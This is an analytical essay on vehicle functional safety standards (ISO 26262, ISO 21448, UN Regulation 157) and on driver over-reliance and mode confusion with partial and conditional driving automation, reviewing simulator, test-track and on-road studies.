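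The same problem arises when a car switches lane centring off because the driver is not paying attention. Becker and colleagues assumed that Level 1 and Level 2 systems do this, as products on the market did at the time. According to one owner's manual, the system might alert the driver and disengage within five seconds. Becker and colleagues also listed this behaviour as an unsafe control action, because it can leave nobody steering. In its table of malfunctions, NHTSA classes a failure to switch off when the driver is inattentive as not hazardous, provided that the driver still gets the right alerts. But switching off while the driver is disengaged can lead to a lane departure.

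Lane centring needs redundancy to keep working after a fault, meaning spare parts or an alternative method that can take over. Brewer and colleagues distinguish two main approaches. A *fail-safe* system detects a fault and goes to a safe state. It might have two controllers that check each other and shut lane centring down if they disagree. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential functions after the first fault. It might have three controllers that vote, so two working ones can overrule a faulty one.

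The team judged that a fail-safe system without redundant steering is generally adequate for an engaged driver. For a disengaged driver, the manufacturer would have to analyse in detail how people use the system and how it communicates with them. One compromise combines fail-safe lane centring with redundant steering. The system calculates the car's path in advance, and if lane centring fails, the steering follows that path until the driver takes over. But if the driver needs ten seconds to refocus on the road, a car at 120 km/h needs a stored path of more than 300 metres.

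Three controllers are of little use if they all command a single steering motor. In a car with electric power steering, a normal safe state after a motor failure is to have the assistance off, because the driver can still turn the wheel by hand. But if nobody is holding the wheel, the steering itself has to be fail-operational, or another system has to be able to turn the car.

Brewer and colleagues list differential braking, in which the car brakes the wheels on one side to change direction, as a possible backup for steering, but elsewhere they consider it unlikely to provide more than minimal control once the main steering has failed. Becker and colleagues add that continuous use can overheat the brakes and make them less effective. Differential braking might hold a car in its lane on a straight road for a few seconds, but it would be a doubtful substitute for steering on a long bend.

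Engineering teams can easily fail to pass these requirements on to each other. Brewer and colleagues rated the steering and brakes assuming that an engaged driver would respond to faults, which is reasonable for a car without automation. A supplier could meet every safety goal for its power steering under that assumption, yet a single fault in the part could still leave a lane centring system unable to steer. The researchers also point out that many of the steering and braking systems then in use were older than ISO 26262.

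### What ASIL D does not protect against

An ASIL D system is less likely than a lower-rated one to develop a fault that leaves an inattentive driver without steering. The rating does not make the driver more likely to watch the road, and it offers no protection when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

A lane-centring system developed to ASIL D could still follow old lane markings towards a barrier at roadworks where old and new markings overlap. The driver would need as much time to notice and steer as after a fault, even though nothing had malfunctioned. Becker and colleagues excluded such perception failures from their hazard analysis. One of their 26 additional safety requirements does call for the system to detect problems such as bad weather, poor lighting and "ghost markings", but detection alone doesn't determine who will steer.

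Better engineering could even make drivers less attentive. In their report, Brewer and colleagues found no definitive evidence that complacency with lane centring was significantly increasing crash risk. One reason they gave was that many systems disengaged so often that drivers apparently didn't trust them. In a magazine test they cite, systems in several luxury cars averaged at least one disengagement per mile over a 50-mile course. Brewer and colleagues expected complacency to become a greater concern as reliability improved. Most of that improvement probably has to come from better perception, since electronic faults are much rarer than one per mile. The work needed for ASIL D may therefore have little effect on trust itself, but it does nothing to counteract complacency.

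Functional safety applies to the equipment that monitors the driver. NHTSA treats a faulty sensor that always reports an attentive driver as a malfunction that can lead to an improper transition of control. Engineers can use ISO 26262 to make such a fault less likely, but this does not ensure that a working monitor keeps people attentive. Brewer and colleagues doubt that force on the steering wheel is enough as the only sign of engagement, because train drivers have learned to reset similar devices while half asleep.

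### Can a component rated QM still be dangerous?

Like ASIL D, the lowest rating, QM, refers only to faults. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that engineers often overlook this limitation. The paper covers the AI software that processes camera, radar and other sensor data in "Level 2+" cars. This is an industry term for Level 2 systems that have more advanced features, such as hands-off driving, but still require the driver to supervise.

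One example is a hands-off feature that should be available only on motorways. The car is on a similar road close to a motorway, and the perception software mistakenly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the system calculates a path that leads out of the lane and into another vehicle or an object.

Abbaspour and colleagues first rated unintended activation of the feature under ISO 26262 as severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which gives QM. They added that the hazard was not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. They then assessed the mistaken location under ISO 21448. Severity and controllability were again S2 and C2, and because both were above zero, the remaining risk needed further assessment.

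Analysts who assign a QM rating have considered only what happens if a component malfunctions. But software can misjudge the road because its training data was inadequate, even when there is no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. A QM rating is therefore no reason to skip the analysis under ISO 21448.

The example is less convincing because the QM rating is doubtful. Controllability depends on whether drivers are able to avoid harm, not on whether they are legally or contractually responsible for doing so. Brewer and colleagues think that, without reliable monitoring, analysts should presume the driver has stopped watching. Controllability then becomes C3, and the rating rises one step, from QM to ASIL A. If the crash also happens at motorway speed, S3 may be the better severity class, which would raise the rating to ASIL B. The perception software may therefore have needed an ASIL, in which case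 it does not show that correctly rated QM components can be dangerous.

Abbaspour and colleagues also misstate how the two standards overlap. They write that there is no corresponding functional safety hazard if either severity or controllability is in class 1. This is true if *both* are in class 1, but an event with S3, E4 and C1, such as losing lane centring with an attentive driver, is ASIL B.

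They also assume rather than show, for the sake of discussion, that the risk in their example is unacceptable, and then derive requirements to reduce it. One requirement is that the software should misjudge whether it is on a suitable road no more than once in ten hours. Their example of an overall target is at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres.

There is a large gap between the requirement and the target. Software that only just met the requirement would make one error every ten hours, which at 100 km/h is 1,000 errors in a million kilometres. Many would be harmless, for instance because the feature was off. In the dangerous cases, C2 means that between 1% and 10% of drivers would fail to prevent a crash, so no more than 10 to 100 of the 1,000 errors could be dangerous if the software is to meet the target. If the driver never intervened, the limit would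 be one. Abbaspour and colleagues expect developers to tighten the requirements if testing shows too much risk, but the test results will depend on how attentive the developers assume the driver to be.

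## Does the standard for hazards without faults cover over-reliance?

ISO 21448 covers over-reliance if the manufacturer could have foreseen it. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road because lane centring usually works is misusing the system, and a design that neither prevents nor detects this misuse may be inadequate. However, the standard excludes deliberate abuse without clearly distinguishing it from misuse, and it leaves manufacturers to work out how much risk is acceptable.

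ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or the SOTIF standard, applies to systems that use complex sensors and software to interpret a situation, especially driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and emergency systems such as automatic braking. It is not meant for older functions such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers have well-established methods.

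### How a car can cause harm without a fault

A *functional insufficiency* is a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance that can contribute to a hazard even when nothing has failed. ISO (2022) gives the example of adaptive cruise control that lets the car get too close to the one ahead because the following distance is incompletely specified. A camera with too short a range has a performance insufficiency, even if its engineers specified the right behaviour.

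An insufficiency may do no harm for years, because only a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in traffic, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor object recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever led it to misidentify this particular sign. The braking becomes a hazardous event if another car is close behind. As in ISO 26262, the outcome then depends partly on whether the people involved can still avoid harm.

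The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Overlapping lane markings at roadworks are a known hazardous scenario for lane centring. A combination of wet asphalt, low sun and a repaired seam in the road may be equally dangerous but remain unknown until a test car encounters it. Developers have to make the risk from known scenarios acceptably low and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low too.

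Clauses 5 to 13 set out the work. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the roadworks case.

| Clause | Task | Lane centring at roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Describe the function and its design | The system follows lane markings while the driver supervises |
| 6 | Identify hazards, evaluate the risk and set acceptance criteria | The car could follow an old marking into a barrier |
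| 7 | Look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, including misuse | The software confuses old and new markings, and some drivers will be reading messages |
| 8 | Change the design to reduce the risk | Improve recognition, restrict the feature, hand control to the driver in time, or act against misuse |
| 9 | Plan the verification and validation | Choose simulations, track tests and road tests |
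| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Drive through overlapping markings |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Drive long distances on varied roads and look for surprises |
| 12 | Decide whether the system is safe enough to release | Weigh the remaining risk against the criteria from Clause 6 |
| 13 | Monitor the system in use | Collect reports of cars that left their lane at roadworks |

ISO 21448 has no counterpart to the ASIL. Its acceptance criteria can be numbers, such as a rate of accidents per kilometre, or comparisons with something drivers already handle. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind. That comparison works for a driver who is holding the wheel, but the same sideways push is more dangerous if the driver's hands are off the wheel.

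### From the 2019 specification to the next edition

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was a 54-page specification written mainly for emergency systems and for Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation. It used the term "triggering events" and had no clause on monitoring cars after their release. The 181-page standard that replaced it in 2022 covers all levels, adds Clause 13 on such monitoring, and explains more precisely how a hazard arises.

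The definition of SOTIF also changed. In 2019 it meant the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies "or by reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons". The 2022 definition refers only to functional insufficiencies. Misuse is still in scope, but analysts now have to connect it to the design, either as a trigger for hazardous behaviour or as something the system failed to prevent or detect. This makes it harder to treat misuse as a separate problem for which the driver alone is responsible.

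ISO is preparing a second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It began the revision on 14 October 2025 and gave it to the working group that handles functional safety. The revision reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The new edition's published scope includes foreseeable misuse and excludes abuse, in the same words as the 2022 edition.

### Direct misuse, indirect misuse and abuse

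ISO defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend, and notes that it can result from overconfidence in the system.

*Direct misuse* can itself trigger hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver might switch on a Level 2 motorway feature in a town, where the car fails to react to a stop sign. The system would not have made this error on the roads it was designed for.

*Indirect misuse* makes a system's error harder to control or the resulting injuries worse, but it cannot cause the error. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system with known perception problems. The system would have made the same error with an alert driver, who could have corrected it.

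The standard does not cover *abuse*, which ISO describes as deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. An example is a Level 2 driver hanging a weight on the steering wheel to make the car detect a hand.

Most over-reliance at Level 2 is indirect misuse, because the driver relies on the car to monitor the road. It can also be direct misuse, as when a driver trusts lane centring on a winding country road, which the designers excluded from its intended use.

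Both kinds count as misuse even if the car deals with them. A driver who falls asleep is misusing the system whether or not a camera detects this and wakes him. Analysts therefore describe the driver's behaviour first and judge the car's response separately.

### When the design should have caught the driver

A system's inability to prevent indirect misuse, or to detect it and limit its effects, can itself be a functional insufficiency. ISO's example is a Level 2 motorway system with a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. Harm occurs only if the system steers along a wrong path, the driver is too inattentive to correct it in time, and the camera fails to detect the inattention. The system in this example has two insufficiencies, one in sensing the road and one in monitoring the driver, and each has its own triggering condition.

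Suppose the system chooses a wrong path once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5% of the time, and the driver-facing camera misses 10% of that inattention. If the three are independent, they coincide once in 200,000 hours. But low sun might affect both the road-facing and driver-facing cameras. If every wrong path occurred in low sun and the driver-facing camera never worked in those conditions, the interval would shrink to 20,000 hours. Analysts who assess the two insufficiencies separately could miss this dependence.

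Under ISO 21448, a specification is insufficient if it is incomplete and leaves the system unable to prevent or detect foreseeable indirect misuse. A manufacturer may still leave out a driver-monitoring camera, but it must then argue that another measure is enough or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, a camera within the system does not count towards the hazard's rating.

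ISO's overview of the causes of hazardous events lists inattentive drivers in two places. It puts inattentiveness caused by poor interface design under causes within the system, and foreseeable misuse under external factors. Both entries fit a driver who looks away because the display gave her the impression that the car needed no supervision. A manufacturer using the first entry would have reason to change the display, while one using the second might settle for a warning in the manual.

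### Where does foreseeable misuse end?

The 2019 specification defined abuse narrowly, as intentional alteration of the system's operation. The 2022 wording, "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", could cover much more. For example, a Level 2 driver who reads messages although the manual tells him to watch the road is acting deliberately and is plainly not using the system as intended. A manufacturer could call this abuse and leave it out of the analysis.

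Other passages in the same standard support a narrower reading of abuse. A note to the definition of misuse excludes only deliberate alterations and use with the intention to cause harm, and a driver reading messages is doing neither. The introduction gives lack of attention at Level 2 as an example of why users need to understand a system's limits. The standard also classes activating a system outside the conditions in the user manual as direct misuse, and drivers may well do this knowingly. If every deliberate breach of the instructions were abuse, misuse would cover little except honest mistakes and falling asleep. The narrower reading therefore fits the standard better, although the text does not settle the matter.

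van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, use yet another definition. For them, abuse is the use of a vehicle by a driver who is incapable of taking over the driving when necessary. That would cover a drunk driver, but also a sleeping one, whom ISO uses to illustrate indirect misuse. They explain that abuse is out of scope because it is unpredictable and nobody can put accurate statistics on it. This is a weak reason, since many countries publish figures on drunk driving, and a trick with a steering-wheel weight becomes predictable once enough people have seen it online. An action can be both deliberate and foreseeable.

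Regulators can draw a different boundary. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to guard against tampering as well as foreseeable misuse.

### TNO's method for finding mode confusion

The Dutch infrastructure ministry was considering whether to add human factors to type approval, the process a vehicle model must pass before sale, and wanted to know if ISO 21448 could help. Van der Ploeg and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, therefore developed a method for approval authorities, who normally see a finished car and its documents, and tried it on mode confusion.

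They distinguish three causes of mode confusion. A driver may misperceive what the system is doing, misunderstand how it works, or fail to grasp what its behaviour means for safety. For example, a driver whose car slows on a hill may think that adaptive cruise control has detected traffic ahead. Another driver may know that a Level 2 system needs supervision without realising how abruptly it can switch off.

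Assessors first use the owner's manual to list the car's driving modes, the conditions each mode requires, and the ways the car and driver communicate. They then draw a state diagram in which each box is a mode and each arrow is an event that moves the car from one mode to another.

For each transition they examine, the assessors draw an interaction diagram with separate columns for the automated system, the interface and the human. The human column shows the driver perceiving a signal, understanding it and deciding what to do. The car may not send a signal, or the driver may miss or misunderstand it. Communication can break down in the same ways in the other direction, when the driver presses a pedal or button. Feedback may also arrive later than the driver expects. Each possible breakdown is a potential functional insufficiency, which the assessors then look for on the road.

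The team tried the method on paper with a Mercedes-Benz EQS and then tested a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf. They chose the BMW for its range of modes, from unassisted driving to Level 3. These were the most important ones for the tests:

- *Assisted Driving Mode* steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and holds the wheel.
- *Assisted Driving Mode Plus* is also Level 2, but allows the driver to let go of the wheel while watching the road.
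- *Personal Pilot* is a Level 3 system for motorway queues at up to 60 km/h, so the driver need not watch the road.

The manual lists more than 30 conditions for Personal Pilot. The road must be dry, the phone network must be available, and the driver must not wear gloves. Many of these conditions are hard or impossible for a driver to check while driving, so the system may stop for reasons she cannot see.

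When the team drew the state diagram, they found that the manual did not make clear which mode the car would be in after Personal Pilot ended, or how the driver was supposed to get from Assisted Driving Mode to the hands-off version. They filled these gaps with simple tests on the car and selected the two transitions for closer study.

### How does hands-off mode start?

According to the manual, the car "automatically" offers Assisted Driving Mode Plus when the conditions are right. The team took this to mean the car would switch modes by itself and show a new icon, and drew their first interaction diagram that way.

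On the road, the dashboard showed that hands-off mode was ready, but the mode did not activate. The test notes record that the team wondered why, then found that the driver has to let go of the steering wheel first. The message on the display only mentioned keeping one's hands in a comfortable position near the wheel, without a direct instruction to release it.

The steering wheel lights did not help either. According to the manual, they should turn green in both assisted modes, but they stayed dark even though the team had switched the option on.

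van der Ploeg and colleagues classed this as mode confusion caused by wrong knowledge of the system, because a driver who had read the manual would still have the wrong idea. They revised the diagram and found no other insufficiency in this transition.

This confusion is probably harmless in itself, because the driver only holds the wheel for longer than necessary. The reverse mistake would be more dangerous. A driver who has learned to start the mode by letting go of the wheel might let go when hands-off driving is not available. It is also debatable whether a vague manual is a functional insufficiency. ISO's definition concerns the specification and performance of the system, although the standard's introduction stresses that users must understand the system properly.

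### The takeover in which the accelerator did nothing

The second transition, the handover from Personal Pilot to manual driving, produced a clearer problem. The team had identified five exchanges between car and driver, starting with the notice that Personal Pilot was active and ending with the driver's takeover. Each exchange could break down in three ways, so the team had 15 potential insufficiencies to look for.

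During one test, Personal Pilot switched on in slow traffic, and within seconds the vehicles ahead began to speed up. The conditions for using the system no longer held, so it prompted the driver to take over immediately, without the advance warning it gives in some situations. The driver saw the gap ahead growing and pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. "Now we are a hazard on the road", he said. He could drive off only when he gripped the wheel firmly.

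According to the study's main text, his hands were lightly touching the wheel, but the test log records no contact. In both accounts, the car did not register him as holding the wheel.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues identified two insufficiencies. First, the driver misinterpreted the request. He understood that he had to take over but thought this meant controlling the speed, because the car was well positioned in its lane and the traffic was pulling away. Second, the car detected the pedal press but did not treat it as a valid takeover, and gave no indication of what was missing. They suggest a spoken or other audible prompt to grip the wheel. Other test drivers had no such trouble when they had no urgent need to accelerate or brake, so the departing traffic was probably the triggering condition.

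The test log suggests another possible reason for confusion. In Assisted Driving Mode, pressing the accelerator overrides the system. In the hands-off version, pressing the pedal suspends distance control until the driver releases it. A driver used to these Level 2 modes has good reason to expect the accelerator to work in Personal Pilot too.

The team discovered this case partly by luck, because the traffic sped up just after Personal Pilot switched on. Their diagram included a driver input that the car fails to interpret, but not the traffic situation that would provoke it. They acknowledge that their tests probably missed other triggering conditions. In ISO's terms, they had turned one unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, but they could not tell how many unknown ones remained.

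In a third observation, the car was travelling at about 25 km/h and had detected roadworks ahead when Personal Pilot gave a message that the mode was "ending soon". The message had no countdown, and the driver took it as an early reminder until a sound and flashing lights signalled him to take over. He was watching the road and responded promptly. The team argue that a driver absorbed in a phone might have missed the message, or assumed that "soon" meant half a minute.

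### What UN Regulation 157 requires during a takeover

Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that the car's response to the accelerator was consistent with Regulation 157, which allows the pedal to switch off a Level 3 lane-keeping system only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise pressing the pedal could leave the car with nobody steering. But it also creates a difficulty for the team, because if the ignored pedal is a functional insufficiency, a safety rule may have helped to cause mode confusion.

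The regulation gives manufacturers more freedom than this suggests, because it distinguishes switching a system off from overriding it. When a driver overrides a system, her input takes priority while the system remains active. Under the United Nations text, the accelerator "may" override the speed control, and this clause does not require a hand on the wheel. BMW was therefore allowed to make the car ignore the pedal, but it could also have let the driver speed up while Personal Pilot continued to steer, as long as the car still met the other requirements, such as keeping a safe distance.

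The regulation's rule for braking is stricter. Braking harder than the system "shall" override the speed control, and again the rule does not require the driver to be holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues write that, according to the manual, the car ignores the accelerator "and/or" the brake when the driver is not holding the wheel. They may mean only that braking does not switch the system off, and they do not report testing the brake. If the car did ignore firm braking, that would be hard to reconcile with the regulation.

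Two further rules concern what the driver understands. The car must ask for a takeover in an "intuitive and unambiguous way", with a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The study does not examine whether BMW's display met this rule, but a driver who responds with his foot has evidently not understood the picture, or not looked at it. Once the Level 3 system is off, the car must not switch automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, so the driver goes straight from doing none of the driving to doing all of it. In the BMW, Personal Pilot did return to manual driving, even when the test had begun in Level 2, which is one of the points the manual had left unclear.

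Under the regulation, a compliant car would also normally give a Level 3 driver more time than the team estimates, which is that she may get only five to ten seconds, or perhaps less, before the automation disengages. The system must keep driving after it has asked her to take over, and it must make the warning more urgent within four seconds. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds before starting its emergency stopping manoeuvre. The driver couldn't tell from the words "ending soon" that she has this long.

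### Is mode confusion the hazard or its trigger?

Van der Ploeg and colleagues do not settle on where mode confusion belongs in the ISO 21448 model. They first treat it as the hazardous situation, then argue that confusion alone is not hazardous and reclassify it as a triggering condition. In their conclusion, they again call it the "primary hazardous event of interest".

Their own example shows why the choice is difficult. A driver on a motorway wants to switch on a hands-off system but presses the button next to it. The car gives no visible feedback, so she believes the system is on and lets go of the wheel. The car drifts into the next lane and hits another vehicle. The wrong button is a triggering condition and the missing feedback is a functional insufficiency. Together they cause the confusion, which contributes to the collision.

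On this account, mode confusion is a cause, which agrees with ISO's remark that it can "directly lead to a hazard". The hazard would be a moving car that nobody is steering. To be consistent, an analyst could treat mode confusion as a cause and rate the resulting events on the road.

The choice affects the result because severity is assigned to events in which someone could be hurt. Mode confusion has no severity of its own, since it can lead to anything from brief puzzlement to a fatal crash. The team recognise that the term covers many hazardous events with different risks, and they did not calculate any of those risks. Their work corresponds mainly to Clause 7, the search for insufficiencies and triggers.

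An approval authority could therefore not tell from the study which of the BMW's problems required a change to the car. The unclear start of hands-off mode may lead to nothing worse than tired arms. The ignored accelerator could lead to a rear-end collision, but to estimate that risk, the authority would have to know several things:

- how often traffic speeds up just after Personal Pilot has switched on
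- how many drivers then press the accelerator without gripping the wheel
- how long they take to correct the mistake
- how often the driver behind fails to react in time.

These figures cannot come from a few drives in one car with people who were looking for signs of confusion. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that an authority could instead ask the manufacturer for "irrefutable proof" that the possible insufficiencies do not occur. No trial with drivers can prove that. As with controllability, showing even a 99% success rate would take hundreds of participants.

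The manufacturer would also need a reliable way to recognise confusion, because a slow reaction can also come from tiredness or distraction. In *Who is driving*, a study at the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, de Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) paused a virtual-reality driving simulation and asked participants which mode they thought was active. This separates what drivers believe from how fast they react, but it interrupts the drive. In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) call for more discussion of how sound assessments of confusion are, since researchers often infer what drivers understand from their behaviour.

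Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, observed and interviewed people using driving automation and found mode confusion and other errors regardless of the interface. A major cause was what the drivers already believed about the systems. TNO's diagrams include a simplified model of the driver's thinking, but the assessors assumed the driver knew only what was in the manual. They list earlier experience with other cars as a subject for future research.

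Van der Ploeg and colleagues expect their method to extend to other problems, such as a driver's workload, with slight adjustments. Over-reliance would probably require larger adjustments. A Level 2 driver who reads text messages while driving may know which mode is on and what it requires of him. In that case, the car has sent the right signal and he has noticed and understood it, so the interaction diagram would show no breakdown.

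## How far do drivers over-rely on partial automation?

Many drivers do other things while partial automation is running, and some fail to step in when needed. When the system was on in a month-long trial around Boston, groups of drivers spent between 6% and 34% of their time on tasks such as eating or using a phone. When researchers staged emergencies, the share of drivers who failed to respond in time ranged from zero to more than a quarter. Only the staged emergencies give percentages comparable to those in ISO 26262.

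### Watching the road without expecting to act

The problem is older than driving automation. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report when it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people supervising automation during a simulated flight overlooked more of its failures if its reliability had been constant than if it had varied. Driving researchers often use the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 phrase "ironies of automation" to mean that the better the automation works, the less attention people pay to it and the less able they are to take over.

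*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Greenlee and colleagues looked for this decline in a driving simulator. For 40 minutes, participants pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Overall they did about as well with Level 2 automation as without it, but their performance fell further with automation as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and found it harder to tell dangerous events from harmless ones.

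Lee and colleagues measured real driving responses, such as braking, rather than button presses. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 regular drivers both drove manually and supervised a hands-off Level 2 system on urban roads. Each drive included six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, and three of them became dangerous. When driving manually, most participants reacted before the potential hazard became a real one, but with automation on they tended to wait until it had.

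The researchers had told everyone that the system could not detect or respond to hazards, so misplaced trust is an unlikely explanation. Having to decide to override the car may be enough to delay a supervising driver, whereas a manual driver can just ease off the accelerator. In the dangerous events, drivers had only two to four seconds before a collision.

In the best-known experiment on this subject, run by Volvo Cars, 76 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented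 these crashes.

The 28% applies to only 76 of the study's 106 participants, though people sometimes quote it alongside the full total. With a sample of 76, the true share could be from about 18% to 39%. The figure also counts only drivers who crashed with their eyes on the object, so the share who crashed for any reason was at least 28%.

Victor and colleagues concluded that a driver's engagement depends partly on understanding that action is needed, and that a driver can look at a threat without understanding this. A driver can therefore appear fully attentive while over-relying on the car. However, the 28% may overstate the problem on public roads. People on a test track can reasonably assume that the organisers won't let them come to harm, and some may have seen no need to swerve for a garbage bag.

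### Steering errors in real traffic

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* found no failures. Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW presented the study in 2023 at the 27th ESV conference, an international meeting on vehicle safety. Twenty people drove on highways in Phoenix, Arizona, in a car that simulated a hands-free Level 2 system. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had extra pedals and a switch that made the car drift towards the right-hand shoulder. Each participant experienced one drift with an urgent warning and, later in the drive, one with no warning.

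The team had usable video of 18 participants, whose reaction times ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. They reacted faster with a warning. All of them steered back, although several crossed the lane marking with one wheel. The safety driver sometimes had to steady the car after a participant reacted too strongly, but never had to act before the participant did.

These results apply only to attentive drivers, because the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention and no other vehicle was close. The drift without a warning always came second, when participants already knew the car could leave its lane. By contrast, Witt and colleagues think the empty shoulder made people slower to react, and they found shorter reaction times in a follow-up study with an object nearby.

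In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 drivers said the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving task, and four thought they did not have to monitor it all the time. Seven of the eight had never used partial automation before. Yet these drivers also watched the road and grabbed the wheel quickly.

Some of Volvo's participants crashed despite instructions about their responsibilities, while BMW's participants steered in time even if they thought the car was responsible. The type of failure probably explains much of the difference. Drivers can see that something is wrong when a car drifts sideways, but a car heading for a stationary object drives normally until the moment it should have braked, so the driver has to predict that it won't brake.

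### Five commutes and a barrier

Neither study lasted long enough for people to develop habits. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich had 45 people drive the same simulated 25-minute commute five times over about two weeks. The drivers had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach, and the hands-free Level 2 system warned them if they looked away for too long.

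In the last drive, the car approached a construction barrier without slowing down or giving a warning, and the display still showed the system as active. The car also did not slow down for a 10 km/h speed limit sign before the barrier. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds to act after passing the sign. Nkusi and colleagues considered the situation controllable for anyone paying attention.

The 22 people in the first group had used a system that handled every situation until then. Nineteen of them intervened only after passing the sign or not at all, and two hit the obstacle. Eight of the 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, counting the two who crashed. (Time to collision is how long it would take to hit the object if the car's speed did not change.)

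The 23 people in the second group had used a system that asked them to take over five times per drive, for example at difficult junctions or in heavy rain. Fifteen intervened after the sign, four of these came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one crashed. This group reacted significantly faster to the silent failure. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that regular, announced limits keep drivers' trust at a realistic level.

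That is plausible, but their comparison is weaker than it looks. They did not assign people to the two groups at random, and they ran one study in spring 2024 and the other that autumn. The second group had more daily drivers, and its members already trusted the system less before their first drive. Some of the difference in reactions may therefore come from the people rather than from what the car did.

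Within each group, habits changed only slightly. Drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time in all five drives. Their individual glances away seemed to get longer with practice, especially in the first group, but the researchers did not test this statistically. The warnings for looking away probably limited how much behaviour changed.

### What changes after a month?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, has run several month-long studies on public roads with MIT's AgeLab. In one, reported in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 people each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks as if it were their own. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts used video to record how often people ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or did anything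 else that occupied their eyes and hands.

Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the participants into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them, and group C after both. The table shows the percentage of time spent on such tasks on motorways and similar roads.

| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
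|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first and second fortnight. This suggests growing complacency, but the data cover very little driving. In the second fortnight, group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes and was distracted for roughly nine of them, so a couple of long meals eaten while driving could have produced the increase. In group A, distraction in the second fortnight did not differ statistically significantly between Pilot Assist and manual driving when all tasks were combined.

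The result for group C is based on much more driving, but this group differed from the others in several ways. Reagan and colleagues had recruited people with more motorway mileage, and the training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas the earlier training had emphasised its limits. It is not known which of these differences, if any, made drivers so distracted from the start.

Over the whole month, weighted by driving time, only group C was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, at about 32% of its time with the system and 17% of its time driving manually. The figures were about 11% and 14% for group A, and about 11% and 12% for group B. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist, which is true of the second fortnight but not of the whole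 month.

Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an article on the first group of drivers, that people who had got used to Pilot Assist were over 12 times more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually. In the later analysis, group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, compared with 0.6% in manual driving, while group B almost never let go.

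A similar study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only through the force on the steering wheel. Over roughly 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In around half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the warnings are a poor measure of inattention.

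Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) explains that drivers had learned how the sequence of warnings worked. They answered the reminders faster but spent more time looking away and doing other things. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

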